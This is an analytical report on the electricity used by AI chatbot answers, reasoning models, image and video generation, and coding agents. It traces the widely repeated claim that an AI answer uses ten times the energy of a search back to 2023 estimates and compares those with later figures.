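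Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, which he compared to running an oven for a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't explain what the figure counts, which models it covers or whether anybody measured it. "Average" could mean the mean across all queries, including long ones, or the energy used by a query that OpenAI considers typical.

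Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed "a real number" but noted that much was missing from Altman's statement. Ritchie gives the number little weight for the same reason. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* misquotes it as 0.034 Wh, a tenth of what Altman wrote.

Epoch AI had reached a similar figure four months earlier, for GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's main model. Its researchers started from the amount of arithmetic in an answer instead of the measured speed of a server:

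- They assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter requires about two arithmetic operations, so a token takes 200 billion.
- An answer of 500 tokens takes 100 trillion operations.
- An H100 GPU can do 989 trillion operations a second in theory. The researchers assumed that it achieves 10% of this in practice, so the answer takes about one second of one GPU's time.
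- With its share of the server and the building, the GPU can draw up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, one second uses 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

The assumption that GPUs work at 10% of their theoretical maximum is the second least certain step, after the size of the model. Epoch AI supported it with the prices that companies charge for running open models. If GPUs worked at their theoretical maximum, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents in rented hardware. The average price was $3.50, which would imply that GPUs worked at about 6% of the maximum if the sellers made no profit.

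Epoch AI's researchers say they tended to choose high values. For example, they assumed 500 tokens, although a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged under 300. They also say that different assumptions could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. The estimate is for a 2024 model, so it can't show how much electricity OpenAI's current models use.

Four figures from different methods lie between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, which is good evidence that a typical answer uses tenths of a watt-hour rather than several watt-hours. But the figures agree less closely than they seem to, because they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI assumes an answer of 500 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues use a median of 300, and Google and Altman give no length. Google's number is a type of median, while Altman's is an average. These differences make it impossible to tell from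 the figures whether Gemini or ChatGPT uses less electricity.

The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues report that a 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant caused 1.14 g of CO2-equivalent emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water. A life-cycle assessment can also include the manufacture of equipment, so converting the emissions to watt-hours would require knowing how much of the 1.14 g came from electricity and how carbon-intensive that electricity was. The answer would have used 3.3 Wh if all the emissions came from electricity and that electricity was as carbon-intensive as the grids that supplied Google in 2024, but neither condition is likely to be true.

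### Why benchmarks disagree

Independent researchers can't measure the electricity use of ChatGPT or Gemini, so they run open models on their own machines. The two best-known projects are AI Energy Score, from the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, and ML.ENERGY, from the University of Michigan. Their results for Llama 3.1 70B differed by a factor of six, even though both projects measure the electricity use of Nvidia GPUs directly.

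Most of the gap probably comes from batching. AI Energy Score sends the model one request at a time, whereas ML.ENERGY runs it on the kind of software that commercial services use, fills the server with requests and measures energy use once the load is steady. In Luo and colleagues' tests, processing one request at a time used about 32 times as much energy per token as running a full server, so a sixfold difference between the benchmarks is not surprising. Differences in answer length may also contribute.

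The gap has since grown. Oviedo and colleagues list a newer ML.ENERGY result for the same model, a median of 0.04 Wh, against an average of 1.72 Wh from AI Energy Score. The difference is about fortyfold, although some of it comes from comparing a median with an average. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat also found high electricity use, about 4 Wh per prompt, for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters running in 2022 on a research system that didn't use batching.

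Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that estimates based on such conditions are four to 20 times too high for large commercial services. The ML.ENERGY team at Michigan makes the same criticism of AI Energy Score in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. Both groups have a stake in this, since Microsoft sells AI services and the ML.ENERGY team runs a competing benchmark, but measurements by Luo and colleagues support their criticism.

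Testing one request at a time is simple to repeat, and the result doesn't depend on how well somebody has tuned the server. But it may mislead even people who only want to rank models. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compares models stored with 16 bits per number and with 8 bits. In batches of eight to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in every test, with a median increase of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256, they used less in nearly every test, with a median saving of 11%. A researcher with a single user and a company with millions may therefore be better off with different versions.

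Benchmarks that count only GPUs also need scaling up before being compared with Google's full figure. Google's data imply that total energy is about 1.7 times accelerator energy. On Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs used 55–59% of the electricity, which implies a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 before cooling and nearly 2 with cooling in an efficient building. Doubling the GPU figure, as Ritchie does, is a reasonable rule of thumb.

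With that correction, the Michigan results are a little below the company figures. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, a conversational answer averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules of GPU energy, or 0.05 Wh, across the models tested. Doubling that gives 0.1 Wh. The tests used newer B200 GPUs and each model's most efficient settings, and many open models are smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots.

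### The 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. This implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024.

They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. Together these give a factor of about 32, which is nearly all of the change. The model improvements alone would have reduced the figure from 7.9 Wh to about 0.34 Wh, and busier machines alone only to 5.7 Wh.

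To make its models more efficient, Google uses designs that activate only a small part of the network for each token, and it stores numbers with fewer bits. It also trains small models such as Gemini Flash to imitate larger ones. A small model uses less energy per token and leaves room in memory for larger batches, which saves further energy.

Much of the fall may thus reflect different models answering the prompts rather than the same model running more efficiently. Google's definition of the median could exaggerate such a change. Suppose that a large model uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.24 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median drops from 8 to 0.24 Wh, a 33-fold fall, but the average drops only from 4.5 to 3.7 Wh. Google's data don't show that this happened, but Google hasn't published the mix of models in either year, so nobody outside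 the company can tell how far its average energy per prompt fell.

Other evidence confirms that energy per answer has been falling, though usually more slowly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says the efficiency of AI tasks is improving at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. New chips account for a fairly modest part of this improvement. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that moving language models from H100 to B200 GPUs reduced energy per token by a median of 35% at the same limits on waiting time.

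Oviedo and colleagues think that techniques already in use or close to it could reduce the energy of a typical answer by another factor of eight to 20. Better hardware and data centres alone would lower their median from 0.31 to 0.16 Wh, better management of requests alone to 0.11 Wh, and better models alone to 0.08 Wh. They add that companies might use the savings to offer larger models and longer answers, in which case the energy per answer would fall by less or even rise. Google's figures stop in May 2025, so they don't show how the energy per answer has changed since.

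## The claim that an AI answer uses ten times as much electricity as a search

An ordinary chatbot answer uses about 0.3 Wh of electricity, roughly the same as Google's 2009 figure for a search. People more often quote 2.9 or 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, ten times as much as a search. That number is a 2023 estimate for older chips and very long answers, and it is probably about ten times too high for an ordinary text answer today.

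### From a remark about cost to a figure for electricity

In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. VOA and The Japan Times (2023) carried the story, which was about how AI would affect the cost of running Google Search. Hennessy was talking about money, and he expected the cost to fall quickly.

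Other cost estimates from the time fit his remark. 9to5Google reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about a fifth of a cent per Google search. Ten times that is about two cents, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said ChatGPT cost a couple of cents or more per conversation.

The conversion to electricity came eight months later, in the journal *Joule*. Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh per search by Hennessy's ten and got about 3 Wh per AI interaction. De Vries, a doctoral researcher at VU Amsterdam, also reached 2.9 Wh by another route. He started from a cost model in Patel and Ahmad's *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), an article on the chip-industry site SemiAnalysis:

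- Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million users a day who each received 15 answers, or 195 million answers in total.
- They calculated that this would take 3,617 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs.
- De Vries assumed that every server drew its maximum of 6.5 kW all day, which comes to 564 MWh.
- Dividing 564 MWh by 195 million answers gives 2.9 Wh each.

Neither calculation used a measurement of ChatGPT's electricity use, so the close agreement between the two results is weak evidence that they are right. De Vries also compared them with a measured figure, 3.96 Wh per request for BLOOM, but BLOOM was the 2022 research system that ran without batching.

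Cost is also a poor guide to electricity use. Patel and Ahmad estimated that ChatGPT's hardware cost $694,444 a day. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 564 MWh would cost about $56,000, or 8% as much. Since chips account for most of the cost, an AI answer could cost ten times as much as a search without using ten times the electricity.

Later critics have traced the figure to different calculations. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to Hennessy and point out that he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied ChatGPT's computing. Epoch AI traces it to Patel and Ahmad's model. Hennessy's lack of inside knowledge is a good reason to discard his calculation, but the 2.9 Wh estimate comes from Patel and Ahmad's server model, so its reliability depends on that model's assumptions.

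### How the figure spread

The IEA used the comparison in its report *Electricity 2024*. An extract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) gives 0.3 Wh for a typical Google search and 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2024) quoted the passage that February.

The IEA almost certainly took the 2.9 Wh from de Vries, because several nearby numbers match those in his paper. Both put Google at 9 billion searches a day and Nvidia's share of the AI server market at 95%. De Vries calculated that the 100,000 servers Nvidia was due to deliver in 2023 could use 5.7–8.9 TWh a year, and the IEA's figure for them is 7.3 TWh, the midpoint of that range.

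The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit that does research for the power industry, published the same comparison in May 2024. Its report, *Powering Intelligence*, cites de Vries's paper as the source. De Vries had written that a request used "at most" 2.9 Wh, because he assumed the servers always ran at full power. EPRI and the IEA both left out this qualification, and the IEA called the figure an average.

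News reports then made a single estimate look like several. The Star's *Power grab*, a news agency story from June 2024, credits the tenfold claim to recent reports by EPRI and the bank Goldman Sachs. Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credits EPRI with the watt-hour figures and adds that AI searches would need nearly 10 TWh more electricity a year, a result that the IEA had published. The summary of *Generative AI*, a column by the computer scientist Anne-Laure Ligozat and de Vries, credits the tenfold figure to the IEA, although the estimate was de Vries's own.

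Luccioni and colleagues examined how widely the claim had spread by April 2025 by reading 100 articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". The 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison appeared in 53 of them. Another 22 gave other precise numbers, such as equivalents in light bulbs or households, which the researchers think probably came from the same figure. Only five called for caution or more transparency. Results for one search phrase can't represent all news coverage, but a curious reader might well type that phrase.

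### The assumptions that later work replaced

Epoch AI repeated the server calculation in February 2025 with newer assumptions and got 0.3 Wh. The table shows how much each change contributed to the difference.

| Assumption | 2023 estimate | 2025 estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 4 times |
| Parameters used for each token | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 times |
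| Chips and their power | A100 servers at full power | H100 servers at 70% of full power | about 1.4 times |
| Energy per answer | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | about 10 times |

The figure of 1.4 is what remains after accounting for the first two changes, so it also includes differences in how busy the chips are. It would be larger if both estimates covered the same equipment, because the 2025 estimate includes cooling and the 2023 estimate covers only the servers.

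The assumed length of the answer accounts for most of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 estimates. The 2023 estimate assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is far longer than most chatbot replies. It works out at 5.2 joules per token, only 2.5 times the 2025 figure of 2.1 joules. On the 2023 assumptions about chips and model, a 300-token answer would have used about 0.43 Wh, provided the prompt was shorter in the same proportion. The tenfold claim would probably never have arisen if Patel and Ahmad had assumed answers of ordinary length.

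They asked readers to challenge their assumptions and believed only that they were "in the correct ballpark". They were estimating costs for investors in early 2023, when OpenAI had not published the size of its model or the length of its answers.

The size of the model is still a guess. The figure of 175 billion parameters came from GPT-3, which used all of them for every token. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters and, like many recent models, used only some of them at a time, in this case a quarter. OpenAI hasn't confirmed GPT-4o's total or the fraction it uses.

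### The ratio with recent figures

If a search uses 0.3 Wh, recent figures suggest that a chatbot answer uses about the same amount of electricity. But the 0.3 Wh figure dates from 2009 and could be wrong by a factor of three, so the table also shows the ratio of answer to search for searches that use 0.1 Wh and 1 Wh.

| Figure for an AI answer | If a search uses 0.1 Wh | If it uses 0.3 Wh | If it uses 1 Wh |
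|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh (Google's median Gemini prompt, 2025) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.31 Wh (Microsoft researchers' median, 2025) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.34 Wh (Altman's average ChatGPT query, 2025) | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 Wh (upper value for a large model, 2026) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.9 Wh (the 2023 estimate) | 29 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

At Ritchie's figure of 0.6 Wh, an AI answer could use twice as much electricity as a search, or six times as much if searches have become three times more efficient since 2009.

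An AI answer that uses 0.3 Wh would use ten times as much electricity as a search only if a search now used 0.03 Wh, a tenth of the 2009 figure. Nobody outside Google can rule that out. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that a short text answer uses about as much electricity as a search, give or take a factor of several.

Averages give a higher ratio than medians. The Microsoft researchers' average of about 0.56 Wh for an AI answer is nearly twice the 2009 average for a search.

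An AI request that includes a long document can still use ten times as much electricity as a search, or more. Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o request with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, used around 2.5 Wh, or eight times the 2009 figure for a search. With 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages, the estimate rises to almost 40 Wh. Both estimates are probably too high, because Epoch AI didn't know whether OpenAI had adopted more efficient ways to process long inputs.

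The tenfold claim may have been too low for some services when it was spreading. In May 2024, when EPRI published its report, the median Gemini prompt used about 7.9 Wh by Google's figures, or 26 times the 2009 figure for a search. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, another 2024 model, is 0.3 Wh, so the ratio that year probably varied widely between chatbots.

### If every search became an AI query

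De Vries also calculated how much electricity Google would need if it answered every search with something like ChatGPT. Patel and Ahmad had estimated that this would take 512,821 A100 servers. At 6.5 kW each, the servers would use 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year. De Vries compared this with Ireland's electricity use and with the 18.3 TWh that all of Google used in 2021. He also cited New Street Research's estimate of about 400,000 servers, which would use 22.8 TWh a year.

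He called the scenario a worst case and didn't expect it to happen. Nvidia couldn't have made that many servers quickly, and they would have cost about $100 billion. Spread over three years, that is $33 billion a year, while he estimated that Search earned roughly $42 billion a year in operating profit. Patel and Ahmad also described it as a thought experiment that was "never going to happen".

In 2026 the IEA published a much lower estimate. It assumed 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, a volume it took to be comparable to all the world's internet searches. This gives about 3.6 TWh a year, or 0.75% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. The IEA described 1 Wh as generous, since it is about three times the figures from Google and OpenAI to allow for requests that use more electricity, such as those that need long reasoning or involve images.

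De Vries's total is eight times the IEA's because his figure for energy per query is 2.9 times as high and his figure for the number of searches is 2.8 times as high.

Patel and Ahmad calculated the number of servers for 320,000 searches a second, which is 27.6 billion a day. De Vries's paper gives 9 billion a day, and the difference is easy to miss because his number is close to the IEA's 10 billion. He divided the 80 GWh by 9 billion and got 8.9 Wh per search. Dividing it by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh, the same as his figure for a ChatGPT request, because both server counts came from the same model.

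The lower count is much better supported. 9to5Google reports 3.3 trillion Google searches in 2022, or 9 billion a day, and de Vries still used 9 billion when he described the scenario in a Scientific American interview, *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*. With that count, his scenario comes to 9.5 TWh a year instead of 29.2. EPRI reprinted both the 29.2 TWh and the 8.9 Wh figures without noticing the mismatch.

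| Calculation | Queries a day | Energy per query | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 scenario, with the search count behind its servers | 27.6 billion | 2.9 Wh | 29.2 TWh |
| The same with 9 billion searches | 9 billion | 2.9 Wh | 9.5 TWh |
| 2026 calculation | 10 billion | 1 Wh | 3.6 TWh |
| The same with Google's 2025 search count | 14 billion | 1 Wh | 5.0 TWh |
| Google's 2025 search count and Altman's figure | 14 billion | 0.34 Wh | 1.7 TWh |

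The IEA's 2024 report based its "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity" on the same 9.5 TWh figure. But that figure is the total for AI searches. Subtracting the 0.3 Wh that each search already used leaves an increase of about 8.5 TWh.

The IEA's 2026 calculation probably undercounts searches, since Google counted about 14 billion a day in 2025. Answering all of them with AI at 1 Wh each would use 5 TWh a year, slightly over 1% of data-centre electricity. The IEA's conclusion is still well supported, because 1 Wh is high for a simple text answer. At about a third of that, the total would be 1.7 TWh, close to what Search probably uses already.

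### Objections to the low figures

Some researchers' main objection to the low figures is how little companies publish to support them. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni and colleagues, June 2025) argues that the tenfold claim spread because journalists and officials had no better figure to use. The paper appeared before Google published its 0.24 Wh figure, and it doesn't discuss any of the estimates near 0.3 Wh.

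Researchers checked 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025 for information about environmental impact. Direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, when developers published it for 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders to estimate their impact.

They also looked at OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure and only 2% through models whose developers had published environmental data directly. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical chatbot users, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT or Gemini. Google and OpenAI have each published a figure per prompt since then, but neither has given one for a named model, so customers still can't compare the electricity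 use of models before choosing one.

Luccioni and colleagues also object to any single figure for "an AI query". In the benchmark results they collected, GPU energy per thousand queries ranged from 0.06 Wh, for a tiny model that picks answers out of a text, to 3,426 Wh, for a large model that writes them. The top of that range is probably too high for a commercial service, because the benchmark runs one request at a time. The variation is still a good reason to state the task and the model with any energy figure, including 0.3 Wh and 3 Wh.

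De Vries raised a different objection in 2023, warning that more efficient models could increase total electricity use by making AI cheaper and more popular, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If that happens, a low figure per answer would be a poor guide to total use. In May 2025, when he was publishing as Alex de Vries-Gao, his university announced new research on AI's total consumption. VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) describes that consumption as "largely invisible" and calls for more oversight. The IEA shares part of this concern, noting that companies that have published figures per query haven't explained what their planned capacity is for.

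People who calculate low figures, such as Ritchie and Epoch AI's researchers, also want companies to publish more. Epoch AI's researchers argue that exaggerated public beliefs about energy use are not in AI developers' interests either. The two sides disagree mostly about how to get the data. Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require detailed reporting for each model. They reject commercial secrecy as an excuse, because food companies list their ingredients and still compete. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026) finds that transparency is still not a priority for many AI companies, but considers ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now. It recommends environmental labels and voluntary groups such as the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France and two United Nations agencies launched in February 2025.

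## Electricity used by reasoning, video and agentic tasks

A long answer from a reasoning model uses about 4 Wh, more than ten times as much as an ordinary chatbot answer. A day of programming with an AI agent probably uses between 1,000 and 5,000 Wh, as much as several thousand Google searches. Generating an image takes about 1 Wh, and estimates for a few seconds of video range from 4 to over 900 Wh. These figures are much less certain than those for ordinary answers, because no company has published energy measurements for a leading commercial agent or video model.

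### Why some requests use more electricity

Reasoning models use more electricity partly because they generate long intermediate working before the answer, and the user may see little of it. Generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much energy.

A long context also raises the energy used per token. The context is everything the model has to take into account, such as attached documents and the conversation so far. The server stores a record of it, which the chip has to read again for each new token. Each conversation has its own record, so batching doesn't spread the energy used for this reading among users. Longer records also reduce the number of people who can share a machine. Oviedo and colleagues give both the extra tokens and the reduced sharing as reasons why long queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones.

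Agents call the model repeatedly, whereas a chatbot usually answers a prompt with one call. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code calls the model to choose the next step, runs a command or opens a file, sends back the result with the whole conversation so far, and repeats this until the job is finished. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions took up almost 20,000 tokens before he had typed anything, and that one message from him could set off five or ten calls.

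Providers store the record of the repeated text between calls so that the model doesn't process that text from scratch. This is called prompt caching, and it saves a lot of energy, but the chip still has to read the stored record. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical call from a coding session, in which the model took in 804 new tokens, reused 153,355 stored ones and wrote 389, about as many as in a chatbot answer. They estimate that the call used 11.5 Wh, and that it would have used 30.1 Wh without caching and only 0.66 Wh if reading the stored tokens took no energy.

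Most image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture in many passes through the model. A video generator does this for dozens or hundreds of frames and also has to keep them consistent with one another.

### Reasoning models

Test-time scaling means having a model do more computation when it is used, to get a better answer. Oviedo and colleagues simulated it with the same formula and the same three large models that they used for ordinary answers, but with a median output of 5,000 tokens, which they put at 15 times the ordinary length. The median energy per query rose 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and the middle half of the simulated queries used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

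The true figure could be higher, because the simulation's speed benchmarks covered outputs of only up to 4,000 tokens and the researchers assumed that servers maintain the same speed on longer ones. In practice, servers slow down. The researchers also cite the ML.ENERGY project's measurement of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on newer B200 chips. Its answers averaged 11,287 tokens, and the GPUs alone used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer.

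A small share of long queries can use most of a service's electricity. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a service's billion daily queries were long, its electricity use would rise from about 0.7 to 1.7 GWh a day. By subtraction, the long queries would use about 1 GWh, or 60% of the new total. Efficiency improvements that the researchers consider conservative would cut the total to 0.8 GWh.

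AI Energy Score found an even larger effect when it tested 40 open models, with reasoning raising energy use 30-fold on average (Fortune, 2025). The length of a model's reasoning can affect energy use more than the model's size. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, SmolLM3-3B, with about three billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh of GPU energy per reasoning query, while a model with 70 billion parameters used 7.6 Wh.

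*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives a median of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. The median is close to the Microsoft researchers' 3.91 Wh, but nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single source, *How Hungry is AI?*, which infers the energy use of commercial models from their speed and assumptions about their hardware.

### The IEA's chart of energy by task

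A chart in the IEA's 2026 report compares five kinds of text task. It covers only GPU energy, so the table also shows each value doubled and converts the doubled values into searches at 0.3 Wh each.

| Task | GPU energy | Doubled | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer, medium model | 0.05 Wh | 0.1 Wh | 0.3 |
| Text answer, large model | 0.31 Wh | 0.6 Wh | 2 |
| Agentic task without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 2.3 Wh | 8 |
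| Answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 15 Wh | 50 |
| Agentic task with reasoning | 50 Wh | 100 Wh | 330 |

The large model is Qwen3-235B-A22B. The other four values come from one 70-billion-parameter model, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, with its reasoning switched on or off. The text and reasoning values are AI Energy Score measurements of open models under benchmark conditions. The IEA calculated the two agentic values from these measurements, assuming a moderate task with four to six calls to the model, and describes them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

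The lowest value looks doubtful because AI Energy Score's earlier result for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, was 1.72 Wh per query, 34 times as high. The answers in the newer test may have been much shorter, or the test conditions may have changed. The chart is therefore more reliable for ranking the tasks by electricity use than for the exact ratios between them.

The figure for a commercial agent could be higher or lower than 50 Wh. Companies that serve many users at once use less energy per call than a benchmark does, but real agents often make far more than six calls.

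### Images and video

Bahi gives a median of 1.2 Wh for generating one image, about the energy of four searches, and a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh. The IEA similarly says that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text query. An image can take less energy than a long reasoning answer because an image model produces the whole picture in a fixed number of passes, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens one after another.

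Video uses much more, and estimates vary widely. Bahi's reference value for a short clip is 124 Wh, about as much as 410 searches. This is the median of only three estimates, which cover clips of at least 4.5 seconds from fairly large or high-quality open models. The lowest, 4.3 Wh, is for a model with 13 billion parameters on a single H100 GPU. The highest, 944 Wh, is for a newer version of CogVideoX. The median of all nine video estimates in the database, including those for smaller models and shorter or choppier clips, is 29 Wh.

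Differences in length, resolution and model size explain much of this spread, so "a video" is too vague a unit for a useful comparison. The tests used modest resolutions. Commercial generators may use more energy because they make sharper and longer clips, or less because their operators run them more efficiently.

### Coding agents

Claude Code logs every call and its token count on the user's computer. Several people analysed their own logs in 2026, so there is good evidence of how many tokens coding agents process. Converting tokens to energy is much less certain, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much energy its models use.

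Couch, who works in software, examined his logs in January and found that his median session involved 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. He estimated the energy used from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input, assuming that each type of token uses energy in proportion to Anthropic's price for it. This gave 41 Wh for the median session and 1,300 Wh for a median working day, when he often ran two or three agents at once. The median day used about as much energy as 32 median sessions, so a few long sessions probably accounted for much of it.

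Zeke Hausfather reported heavier use in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to over 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were stored text that the model read again, and only 0.4% were output. His central estimate for the total is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The central estimate works out to 150 Wh per prompt and 3,000 Wh per day. Most of the range comes from the unknown amount of energy used to process a stored token, which he varied between 1% and 25% of the energy used for a new one.

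Hausfather's estimate relies partly on Couch's work, so the two estimates support each other less than independent ones would. One of Hausfather's three methods uses Couch's figures for energy per token, and another infers energy from prices, as Couch does. Bahi's values for coding agents come from Couch's and Hausfather's logs, and he calls them the least certain in his database.

Vartziotis and colleagues show how much electricity estimates depend on the method used to convert tokens into electricity use. They analysed one engineer's use of Claude Code between June and August 2026, which came to 42 sessions and nearly a billion tokens. EcoLogits, a widely used estimation tool, gives a total of about 10 kWh, while their own model gives about 250 kWh.

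EcoLogits bases its estimate on output tokens and leaves out the context, so its figure is almost certainly too low. The researchers' figure may be too high, and they place it at or towards the high end of the plausible range. Reading stored context accounts for about 90% of their estimate, but they had checked their model only against requests with 500 tokens of input, hundreds of times fewer than in the engineer's calls. Couch's figures per token give 67 kWh for the same log, between the other two estimates.

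The engineer's habit of starting new tasks in existing sessions also raised the researchers' estimate. The stored text read in each step grew fivefold over a session because new tasks carried the history of old ones. Starting every task in a new session would have cut the estimate by about 60%, though the real saving would be smaller if the agent then had to look up information again.

Only one figure here comes from metering an agent, and it is for a small model on consumer devices. *AgentStop* (2026) ran an open model with 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An attempt could take 50 to 60 calls and up to ten minutes, and failed attempts used about 3 Wh each. That is ten times the figure for a search but a fiftieth of Hausfather's estimate per prompt, so an agent with a small model and short contexts can use fairly little electricity.

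### A day of agentic coding in searches

The table shows the estimated electricity use for an average weekday in the engineer's log, calculated by multiplying the daily tokens in the main conversation by Couch's estimates of energy per million tokens.

| Kind of token | Tokens per weekday | Energy per million | Energy per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text read again | 18.4 million | 39 Wh | 719 Wh |
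| New text processed and stored | 947,000 | 490 Wh | 464 Wh |
| Text written by the model | 71,000 | 1,950 Wh | 138 Wh |
| Other new text | 3,300 | 390 Wh | 1 Wh |
| Total | 19.5 million | | 1,322 Wh |

The day's 1,322 Wh equals about 4,400 searches at 0.3 Wh each, or one every six or seven seconds for eight hours. It equals about 13,000 searches if a search now uses 0.1 Wh, and about 1,300 if a search uses 1 Wh. The total excludes tasks that the main agent handed to helper agents, which accounted for at least 6% of all tokens.

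Other estimates for a day of heavy agent use range from a few hundred watt-hours to nearly 5,000:

| Estimate | Energy per day | Searches at 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's log, converted with EcoLogits | 190 Wh | 630 |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 Wh | 4,300 |
| The engineer's log, converted with Couch's figures | 1,322 Wh | 4,400 |
| Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user | 2,400 Wh | 8,000 |
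| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | 10,000 |
| The engineer's log, converted with the researchers' model | 4,900 Wh | 16,000 |

Ritchie's figure assumes 24 agentic tasks at 100 Wh each, twice the GPU energy in the IEA's chart. Excluding the EcoLogits figure, which leaves out most of what an agent does, the estimates differ by a factor of about four. All of them describe people who use agents heavily, so multiplying them by the number of AI users would greatly overstate total demand.

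### Choosing a unit of work

An agent's electricity use can look small or large depending on the unit. Hausfather's 170 kWh averages about 12 Wh per call to the model, equal to 40 searches, or 150 Wh per prompt, equal to 500 searches. His median session used about 600 Wh, equal to 2,000 searches. Per token, the agent appears more efficient than a chatbot. It used about 53 Wh per million tokens, while a chatbot that uses 0.3 Wh for a 1,000-token exchange uses 300 Wh per million. The agent's figure is lower because nearly all its tokens are stored text, which takes less energy to process.

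Prompts are a poor unit for measuring electricity use because the amount of work each one starts varies so much. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. One person might type "fix this bug" and leave the agent to work for an hour, while another might give it the same job in 20 short steps.

Energy per successfully completed task is a fairer measure, but it has to include failed attempts. Vartziotis and colleagues recommend it because a model that uses less energy per call may need more calls or fail altogether. In *AgentStop*, the agent solved 18.8% of the problems. If successful attempts used about 3 Wh, as failed ones did, each solved problem took about 16 Wh including failed attempts, or about five times the energy of a single attempt.

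Agents can also complete very large pieces of work. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes how agents spent two weeks in October 2026 producing versions of a software package in seven programming languages. They read 4.73 billion tokens. Even if all of that was stored text, Couch's figures imply at least 184 kWh, or over 600,000 searches. It makes more sense to compare this with the electricity programmers would have used to write the same software, because nobody would have done the job by searching.

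For an office task, a prompt's electricity use can first be compared with that of the person's computer. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so it uses as much electricity in three hours as an average prompt, 150 Wh. If the prompt saves three hours of work and the laptop is off for that time, the electricity saved roughly equals the electricity used. Avoided searches make little difference, since even 50 of them would save only 15 Wh.

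Agents probably increase electricity use overall. Hausfather typed about 20 prompts a day, and those prompts would have to save 60 hours of laptop time a day to offset the electricity they used. People also tend to use the time they save for other work, with the computer still on. Counting office lighting and heating would favour agents only if the office closed earlier or needed less space.

### How fast these uses are growing

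Agents and reasoning models are spreading, but no public statistics show their share of the world's AI use. The IEA reports that major AI companies' active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold over about a year. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds, which could reflect heavier use, higher prices or more business customers. The IEA also reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, but that figure includes training and every other AI task.

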